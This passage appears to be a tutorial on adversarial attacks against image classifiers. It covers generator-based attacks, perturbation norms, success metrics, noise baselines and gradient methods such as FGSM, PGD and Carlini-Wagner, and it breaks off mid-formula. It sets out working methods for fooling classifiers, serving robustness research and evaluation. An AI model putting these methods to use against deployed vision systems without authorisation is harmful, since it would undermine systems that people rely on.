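# Generating adversarial examples with a trained network: how attack strength is measured and why it varies with architecture

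## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the networks involved in an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and the inputs here are images. In the best-known case, a photograph of a panda is changed too slightly for a person to see, and a well-trained network then labels it "gibbon". The difference between the changed image and the original is called the perturbation, and it was surprising how small it could be. Attacks of this general kind are older than the term "adversarial example". *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) recounts that researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004 by editing the text of emails.

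Most attacks compute the perturbation for each image from scratch. The alternative is to train a second neural network, the generator, which takes an image or random noise and outputs a perturbation or a finished adversarial image in one pass. How often the result fools a classifier depends a good deal on architecture, meaning the kinds of layer in a network, how many there are and how they connect.

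### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 in all. The network passes this list through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

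pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest probability, which here is the first.

The loss measures how wrong the network's output is during training. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.42 if the first class is correct and about 2.3 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many images. Each adjustment uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose a little. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward sweep through the layers.

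Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, which has one number for every pixel value. The sign of each number shows whether raising or lowering that pixel value increases the loss, and its size shows how fast. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image. For a small perturbation η and a gradient g, the loss changes by roughly the sum of the products ηᵢgᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker maximizes this sum by changing every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

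The gradient only approximates how the loss changes near the current image, and it changes as the image moves, so stronger gradient attacks take many small steps. Raising the loss is a sensible way to seek a wrong label, but it does not guarantee one, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

### The discovery, and an explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported adversarial examples in deep networks. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. On photographs the changes were invisible, and the same altered image often fooled other networks with different architectures or training data, a property now called transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that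 deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Take a unit that outputs a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If each input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn. This rise grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. (Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum.) Their clearest evidence is a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Under this perturbation its error rose to 99%, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, which is large but leaves the digits readable. So nonlinearity is not necessary for the effect. Whether linearity explains most of what happens in deep networks is less clear. Wiyatno and colleagues still called the cause an open question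 in 2019, and listed other possible explanations such as memorisation of the training data and reliance on fragile statistical patterns in it.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, the target class. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, write both as a search for the nearest image that does the job. With x the original image, x′ the altered one, f(x) the label the classifier gives to x, t the target class and d a measure of distance:

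- untargeted: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- targeted: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t

The other common form fixes the allowed distance in advance, as a budget ε, and spends it on the loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey of more than a hundred attacks, use this version:

- untargeted: maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
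- targeted: minimise L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L(x′, y) is the loss on the altered image when y is treated as the correct label, and the bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation. Training changes the network to lower the loss on the correct label. An untargeted attack changes the image to raise that loss, while a targeted attack changes the image to lower the loss on a chosen wrong label.

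The first untargeted version aims to change the classifier's original prediction, and the second aims to produce high loss on the true label. This small difference matters when the classifier already gets an image wrong, because changing the prediction might correct it.

Targeted attacks are usually much harder than untargeted ones. A large label set contains near-duplicates, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a Siberian husky classified as an Alaskan malamute, which is easy and not very alarming. A targeted attack may have to get the husky classified as an aeroplane, which is harder and more alarming. Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives iterative methods 10 steps per image for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

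### Victim, surrogate and generator

An attack with a trained generator involves up to three networks. The attacker creates the generator and uses it to fool the victim classifier. The surrogate classifier is one whose weights the attacker has, and the attacker uses it in place of the victim to build the attack. If the attacker has the victim's weights, one network fills both the victim and surrogate roles.

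A generator learns what fools a classifier only through the surrogate. During training, the surrogate receives the generator's output for each image, and a loss measures how far the surrogate's own output is from what the attacker wants. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the surrogate into the generator, but training updates only the generator's weights. After enough images, the generator has learned a general way to perturb images against that surrogate, which the attacker then tries on the victim.

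An attack therefore depends on the architectures of the generator, the surrogate and the victim. The generator's architecture limits which perturbations it can produce. If its last layer has a separate weight for each output pixel, it can add a fixed shape to the same corner of every image, whereas a generator made of small sliding filters can more easily alter the texture already there. The surrogate's architecture shapes the gradients that train the generator, and so the kind of weakness the perturbations exploit. The victim's architecture helps determine whether it shares that weakness. Gradient attacks show that the victim's architecture can make a large difference. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one standard gradient method, run on a surrogate called ResNet-50, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.9% of images, another convolutional network (VGG-16) on 57.9%, and a vision transformer on 14.5%.

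The three effects are hard to separate because each published success rate is measured for one combination of generator, surrogate and victim. Even with the same architecture, a surrogate and a victim are different classifiers if they were trained from different random starting weights.

### The designs that recur

Until about 2020, nearly all image classifiers were convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the filter detects the same local pattern everywhere. Pooling layers between convolutions shrink the resulting grid of outputs, typically by keeping the largest value in each 2×2 block.

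**VGG** has the plainest design of these networks. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes it as a stack of 3×3 convolutions, with pooling at intervals and three fully connected layers at the end, in which every input feeds every output. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover the same area as one 7×7 filter, with fewer weights. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are named for their 16 and 19 layers with weights.

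**ResNet** uses skip connections, which add each block's input x to its output. The block then computes F(x) + x, so its layers need only fit the difference F(x). *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design because simply stacking more layers had stopped working. A plain 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one, even on its own training images. Skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error on test photographs from 28.5% to 25.0% and made networks of 152 layers trainable. ResNet-50, with 50 layers, is a very common surrogate.

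**Inception** networks work at several scales at once. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes modules that each run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling step in parallel on the same input, then join the results. The first such network, GoogLeNet, is the one that misclassified the panda as a gibbon. Attack papers more often use Inception-v3, a successor, or Inception ResNet v2, which adds skip connections.

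**Vision transformers** lack most of a convolutional network's built-in bias towards local patterns and must learn most such structure from data. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector, and adds a code for its position. With 16×16 patches, a 224×224 image gives 196 patches. The layers that follow use self-attention. For every patch, a layer computes from the patches' contents how much weight to give each of the others, then mixes their vectors accordingly. Information can cross the whole image in a single layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring positions. Trained only on a mid-sized dataset, these transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but with 14 million to 300 million training images they matched or beat them. Later designs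 such as Swin restore some locality by computing attention within windows.

Generators are usually **encoder-decoder networks**, because these output an image, whereas a classifier outputs a list of scores. The encoder shrinks the image step by step into a small grid with many values at each point, and the decoder enlarges that grid back to full size. This process loses fine detail, and Baluja and Fischer found that their convolutional generators had trouble redrawing edges for this reason. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), designed for outlining cells in microscope images, avoids the problem by copying the encoder's grids to the decoder at matching sizes.

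### Datasets

Three collections of labelled images account for most of the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28×28, greyscale | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | varies; usually 224×224 or 299×299 at the classifier's input, colour | 150,528 or 268,203 |

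ImageNet here means the 1,000-class version, which has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Results do not carry over easily from one row to the next. A 224×224 ImageNet input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so by the linear argument the same ε per value moves the output 192 times as far, provided the weights have a similar average size. ImageNet also requires a bigger generator to produce images of that size, and it has a hundred times as many possible target classes.

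### What a generator costs and what it saves

Attacking with a generator shifts computation from the attack itself to training beforehand. Baluja and Fischer trained their generator against Inception ResNet v2 in hours, whereas training the classifier takes weeks. Each run used 6,400 steps of 20 images, or about 128,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. An iterative attack with 10 steps per image would use the same number of passes on 12,800 images, and one with 300 steps would use them on fewer than 430. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the generator, which is not trivial. Once trained, the generator needs one forward pass per new image, with no gradients and no further access to the classifier. Unless the generator is much larger than the classifier, this is faster than even a single-step gradient attack.

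A generator is less flexible than an iterative attack because it produces only one output for each image and can't keep refining it if the attack fails. Early generators were also each limited to a single target class. Baluja and Fischer trained separate networks for binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra, and an attacker who wanted to be able to target every ImageNet class would have had to train a thousand networks.

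## Perturbation budgets and success rates

An attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any classifier, so a success rate is meaningful only when reported with the perturbation budget ε. Researchers also measure perturbation size and count successes in several different ways, so the same attack can look strong in one paper and mediocre in another.

### Three norms and the images they allow

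Write δ for the perturbation, with one entry δᵢ for each of the image's n pixel values. Nearly all budgets use one of three norms:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change at all.

An L-infinity budget lets every value move up or down by as much as ε independently, so the allowed images fill an n-dimensional cube centred on the original. An L2 budget allows a ball around the original, so the attacker can change every value slightly or concentrate the change in one patch. An L0 budget of k lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each to any colour, and the result is often visible. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked handwritten digits under all three norms. Their L0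 changes were noticeable, while almost none of their L2 changes were. They count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change. An earlier attack counts each colour value separately, which can triple the figure.

The L-infinity and L2 sizes of a perturbation constrain each other:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞

If every value in an image changes by the full L-infinity budget, the L2 size of the perturbation is √n times that budget, where n is the number of values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388, and an L-infinity budget of 10 on the usual 0 to 255 scale permits an L2 size of up to about 3,880. An L2 budget of 2,000 allows a change of about 5 per value (root mean square) if the attacker spreads it evenly. It also allows the attacker to change 61 values, or about 20 pixels, from 0 to 255, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Each of these two budgets therefore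 permits some perturbations that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the common L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits an L2 size of up to about 1.74 on a 0 to 1 scale.

The budgets of 2,000 (L2) and 10 (L-infinity) come from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a classifier on most images it is added to. They wanted patterns much smaller than the images, whose average norms are about 50,000 (L2) and 250 (L-infinity), so each budget is about 4% of the average image norm. The choice of norm changed which architecture looked weaker. Under the L-infinity budget, their patterns changed the label on 93.3% of images for CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, and 78.3% for VGG-16. Under the L2 budget, the rates were 85.6% for CaffeNet and 90.3% for VGG-16.

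In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained generators to make adversarial patterns under L2 and L-infinity budgets. One generator produced a bird-like shape in the top left corner under the L2 budget. Another spread its changes over the image under the L-infinity budget, using the full allowance at each pixel.

Perturbation budgets are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the pixel scale and, for L2 budgets, on the image size. A budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale is 0.039 on the 0 to 1 scale, and some authors give only the number. An L2 budget of 2,000 averages 5.2 per value at 224×224 but 3.9 at 299×299. Much recent work on transfer avoids the dependence on image size by using an L-infinity budget of 16/255, as Wang and colleagues do in their benchmark.

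### Holding a generator to its budget

A generator produces a perturbation for an image it has never processed before, so the perturbation's size has to be limited. There are three common ways to do this, one of which doesn't guarantee that the perturbation stays within the limit.

**A penalty in the loss** discourages large perturbations during training. The attacker minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is low when the attack succeeds and the constant c sets the trade-off. Carlini and Wagner apply this to one image at a time, searching for a good c for each. A generator uses one c for all images, and the penalty no longer applies after training. Poursaeed and colleagues object that Baluja and Fischer's generators, which are trained with a distance penalty, have no fixed bound on perturbation size and might produce detectable changes.

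Carlini and Wagner found that penalising the L-infinity norm can also make the search oscillate. The norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so if one entry is 0.50 and another is 0.49, the penalty's gradient reduces only the first. On the next step the two may swap places.

**Rescaling** multiplies the generator's whole output by one number. Poursaeed and colleagues use

min(1, ε / ‖δ‖)

which leaves a small perturbation alone and shrinks a large one to exactly ε. This guarantees the limit for whichever norm the attacker puts in the formula. They then add the perturbation to the image and clip the result to the valid pixel range. That last step is safe, because the original value already lies in the range and clipping can only move the new value closer to it. The drawback is that under L-infinity a single outlier weakens everything else. If one entry is 40, the rest are 10 and the budget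 is 10, rescaling cuts the rest to 2.5.

**Clipping each pixel** trims only the values that overshoot. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, let the generator G output a complete image and then force each value into the interval from x − ε to x + ε:

x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)))

The outer clip keeps the values within the valid pixel range. Clipping guarantees an L-infinity budget, and in the example above it would leave the other entries at 10. It gives no useful L2 guarantee beyond the √n conversion. Once a value has passed its limit, a small change in the generator's output doesn't change the clipped value, so the gradient through that pixel is zero and the generator can't learn from it. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem when they clipped pixels to the valid range inside an iterative attack.

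Rescaling and clipping keep their guarantee only if the attacker measures from the original image. An attack published in 2024 ran for up to 20 rounds, each limited to 8/255, but every round started from the previous round's output, so the changes could add up. Fort (2025) reran the code in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* and found perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, which could have reached 160/255 by the last. Measuring x′ − x on the finished images would have caught the mistake, which the attack's developers acknowledged. They had reported near-zero accuracy for the defence, whereas Fort measured over 20% on a 100-class dataset with the limit enforced. However, Fort had co-written the defence and tested a stronger version than the one originally attacked, so the bug may not account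 for the whole difference.

### Rounding to a real image file

Attack code usually treats pixel values as real numbers, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attack that works on the real-valued image can fail after rounding. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) calls this the discretization problem.

Rounding matters more when the budget is small. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects success when changes are 10% of the pixel range. But they also fooled Inception-v3 on some images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each value, a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding can undo a good part of an attack that small. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) also reports that the newest attacks of its time made changes small enough for rounding to have a large effect.

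Rounding pixel values to whole numbers cannot make a perturbation exceed a whole-number L-infinity budget. If the original value is 100 and the limit is 10, any value between 90 and 110 stays in that range when rounded. Rounding can make a perturbation exceed an L2 budget, because it can move each value by up to 0.5, which adds at most 194 to the perturbation's L2 size for a 224×224 color image.

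Wang and colleagues found that several studies still evaluate floating-point images without ever saving them. They recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing. PNG preserves the rounded pixel values exactly, but JPG compression changes them again and can push some past the perturbation limit.

### What counts as a success

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. After an attack it labels 300 correctly, all of them among the original 800, and its label has changed on 600 images. Five measures in common use give five different numbers:

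| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Misclassified after the attack | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Success on images first classified correctly | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
| Fooling rate | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Rise in error rate | 70% − 20% | 50 points |

**Robust accuracy** is the share of images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice it means accuracy under the strongest attack tried. If the attack in the example is a single generator, 30% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since another attack might succeed on more images. When several attacks are available, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends combining them image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

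**Attack success rate** is defined in two ways. Wang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified adversarial images by the total number of adversarial images, which gives 70% here. This version counts the classifier's existing errors as successes, so an attacker who changes nothing scores 20%, and a less accurate classifier looks easier to attack. The second version excludes those errors by counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

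**Fooling rate** is the share of predictions that change, regardless of the true labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it for universal perturbations, and much of the work on generators has followed them. In the example, 100 of the 600 changes are from one wrong label to another, which doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy.

The 70%, 62.5% and 60% would be equal if the classifier had labelled every image correctly before the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that authors often, but not always, require this. Poursaeed and colleagues treat accuracy and fooling rate as closely related because they assume an accurate classifier, which is reasonable for easy datasets but less so for ImageNet.

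In a targeted attack, images that already have the target label should not count as successes. The choice of target also strongly affects how large a perturbation the attack needs. On handwritten digits, one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a mean L2 distance of 1.9 to reach the easiest wrong digit, 3.5 to reach a random one and 6.0 to reach the hardest (on the 0 to 1 scale). Targeted success rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both report how the targets were chosen.

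### How much plain noise achieves

Some predicted labels change under any disturbance, including random noise, and those changes should not count as successes for an attack. Naseer and colleagues measured this on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by comparing Gaussian noise with generators trained against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The generators had no access to the attacked networks, to ImageNet or to its labels. The table gives fooling rates for the noise and for two of the generators, one trained on comics and the other on X-rays.

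| L-infinity budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| 10 | Generator, comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| 10 | Generator, X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| 16 | Gaussian noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 16 | Generator, comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| 16 | Generator, X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
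| 32 | Generator, comics | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | Generator, X-rays | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

At a budget of 10, the X-ray generator fools ResNet-50 on 22% of images, but noise alone fools it on 18%, so the generator adds only 4 percentage points. At a budget of 32, noise alone changes most of VGG-19's labels, so a fooling rate of 60% there would not show that the generator is effective.

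The noise baseline also depends on the victim model's architecture. Noise degrades VGG-19 more than DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones), and the difference is 21 points at a budget of 32. Part of VGG-19's apparent weakness to the generators is therefore a weakness to any disturbance. Subtracting the noise row is better than ignoring the noise, but it is a crude correction because, at that budget, noise leaves VGG-19 only 39 points to lose and DenseNet-121 60.

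At an L2 norm of 2,000, random vectors changed CaffeNet's label on 10% of images, while the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed it on 85%. They estimate that a random vector would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most images.

### Smallest distances and curves over epsilon

Some attacks search for the nearest adversarial image with no limit on perturbation size. Every such attack should eventually succeed, so the success rate is uninformative and papers report the median or mean distance instead. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that papers are difficult to compare because some report success at a fixed budget and others report median distance.

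A curve contains both kinds of information. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness–perturbation curve as

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

where d(x) is the smallest distance at which an attack fooled the classifier on image x. One run of a minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve, since the researcher only has to sort the distances. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point. Either way, the true smallest distance may be less than the attack found, so the measured curve can only flatter the classifier.

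*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports enough data points to show how attack success changes with the perturbation budget. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples, and the "friendly" version uses milder ones.

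| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| Friendly adversarial | 79.5% | 72.8% | 65.3% | 49.9% | 23.0% |

The last two curves cross somewhere between 4/255 and 8/255, so which method does better depends on the budget. The median distance barely distinguishes them, because both classifiers fall to half accuracy just below 4/255. Crossings like this are common in Scionis and colleagues' larger comparison. When they varied ε, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in the L-infinity ranking.

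The area under a robustness curve gives a single number without requiring a choice of ε, but it depends on the classifier's accuracy before the attack. Scionis and colleagues instead measure how far each classifier's curve falls below the best robustness any tested classifier reaches at each ε. The resulting ranking still depends on which classifiers are tested.

A budget at which every attack succeeds, or every attack fails, hides the differences between attacks. Naseer and colleagues compared their method with that of Poursaeed and colleagues, with full access to the victim, Inception-v3. At a budget of 13, the fooling rates were 99.8% for Naseer's generator trained on comics and 99.5% for Poursaeed's method. At 10 they were 99.7% and 98.3%, but at 7 they were 98.9% and 85.3%.

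Plotting success rate against perturbation budget also reveals broken experiments. Success should never fall as the budget grows. At an L-infinity budget of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so a classifier that still beats random guessing points to a faulty attack.

### Norms and what people notice

Budgets are usually kept small so that people do not notice the change, but norms are a poor measure of what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that shifting or rotating an image slightly produces a large norm even though a person can barely see the difference, while removing a few important edges can change what a person sees even though the norm is small. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*,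 collected human ratings of adversarial images and concluded that Lp norms, the family that includes all three norms above, do not correlate with human judgement.

Perturbations at the common budgets are not reliably invisible either. The 2025 study of adversarial training also included a test in which 330 people judged whether 224×224 bird photographs had been altered. They spotted most of the altered ones at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking for changes, so a casual viewer would presumably notice fewer. But the usual ImageNet budget is 16/255, twice the larger of these two.

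Visibility also varies between attacks with the same budget. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks limited to 8/255 and finds that one has 7.7 times the perceptual distance of the other, because it alters 99.3% of pixels instead of 61.3%. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on vision-language models, all at a budget of 16. Ten participants had to choose the 20 images that looked most altered from a set of 40, all of them adversarial. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, which uses a trained generator, and about 30% of those from each of the two least visible methods. These percentages are relative, because choosing 20 of 40 images fixes the average at 50%.

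Several image-quality measures could supplement the norms:

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change. For a fixed image size it is just the L2 norm on another scale: an L2 size of 2,000 at 224×224 is always 33.9 decibels.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical images.
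- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a trained network and measures how far apart its internal responses are. Lower means more alike.

Evidence is mixed on how well these measures match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested when people first notice a difference, and neither SSIM nor distances between network responses matched their judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared several types of attack at several strengths and found that LPIPS tracked visibility well. Both results can hold if LPIPS is good at separating obvious changes from subtle ones but poor at locating the threshold between them. An attacker can also optimise against a quality measure directly, which is one reason *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine of them. *RAID* (2025),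 a dataset of adversarial images, gives average SSIM values of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible.

Researchers still use norms because they are exact, easy to check, and let everyone apply the same limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also argues that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, although resisting such changes does not make it safe. These are good reasons to use norms as shared limits for testing attacks and defenses, but a change that stays within the budget is not necessarily imperceptible.

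### Faults in reporting

Besides the unsaved images, Wang and colleagues list three problems that make published success rates hard to compare.

The first fault concerns old model weights. The software library torchvision has replaced its trained ResNet weights with more robust ones, produced with stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Two papers can therefore report attacks on "ResNet-50" that were run on different classifiers. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights. In studies of architecture, a change in training can be mistaken for a difference between designs.

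Success rates are also hard to compare when the amount of computation is unreported. Many recent attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step, so ten steps may take as much computation as hundreds of ordinary ones. Similarly, reporting only the time for a generator's forward pass leaves out the computation used to train it.

They also warn against ranking attacks from different categories, such as a generator and a method that transforms the input before computing gradients. Attackers can often combine such methods, so it is more useful to measure how much each one adds. Their benchmark compares methods within categories, on 1,000 images. At that sample size, a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about three points either way, which is larger than some of the differences that papers present as improvements.

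## Attacks computed from gradients, one image at a time

Researchers compare generators with attacks that run a new search for each image. These attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so the attacker needs the weights of the victim model or a surrogate. The attacks differ mainly in how many gradients they compute and how they use each one.

### The fast gradient sign method

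Take a linear classifier with two classes and a score s = w·x + b. A positive score means class A and a negative one class B. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which is the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes every product ε|wᵢ|, the most that an L-infinity budget allows. The largest change in the score is therefore

max w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

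Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose an image has four pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), with w = (0.5, −2, 1, −0.5) and b = 0.35. The score is 0.35, so the label is A. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4. The altered image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), its score is −0.05, and the label changes to B. Of the 16 ways to move all four values by exactly 0.1, only this one changes the label.

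The best perturbation depends on which norm limits its size. The perturbation above has an L2 size of 0.2. Under an L2 budget of 0.2, the attacker can lower the score further by making δ proportional to w, which lowers it by 0.2 × ‖w‖₂, or about 0.47. But this moves the second value by 0.17, which is more than the L-infinity budget allows.

A deep network has no single w, so Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient of the loss in its place. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

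x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method requires one forward and one backward pass. For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, it finds the most damaging perturbation within the L-infinity budget. For deep networks it only approximates that perturbation, though often well enough. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it caused error rates of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

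The approximation fails when the slope changes between the original image and the edge of the budget. For example, if changing one pixel by a changes the loss by a − 3·max(0, a − 0.03), the loss rises until a = 0.03 and then falls twice as steeply. The gradient at a = 0 is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes the pixel by 0.1. This lowers the loss by 0.11 and makes the classifier more confident in the correct label.

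### Projected gradient descent and momentum

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: return any value that has left the interval from x − ε to x + ε, or the valid pixel range, to the nearest allowed value.
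5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with clip standing for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The method without the random start is usually called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) or the basic iterative method. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead of clipping each value.

Attacks that take several gradient steps succeed much more often than attacks that take one. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with full access to the model and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. FGSM, which takes one step, succeeded on 49.2% of images, and an attack with ten steps of 1.6/255 succeeded on 99.6%.

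PGD can still stop at a point where the loss is high but not the highest within reach. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that made PGD the standard test, examined this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar. The paper concluded that a classifier that resists PGD should resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Later evaluations found that conclusion too optimistic for classifiers with uninformative gradients.

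Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that 20 to 100 steps take about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

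xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁))

The decay factor μ sets how much older gradients count. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps one very steep step from dominating. If one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, and μ is 1, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4. At the third step, plain PGD would reverse the direction in which it changes the pixel, while MI-FGSM would keep the same direction because the total is still positive.

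In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, momentum barely raised the success rate against ResNet-50 itself because that rate was already close to its maximum. Momentum is mainly useful for transfer, and it raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Hou and colleagues also found MI-FGSM stronger than I-FGSM and PGD for the same amount of computation on three sets of small photographs, although it was much weaker when they used fewer steps.

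### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD spends a fixed budget, whereas the attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen target class t. Its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

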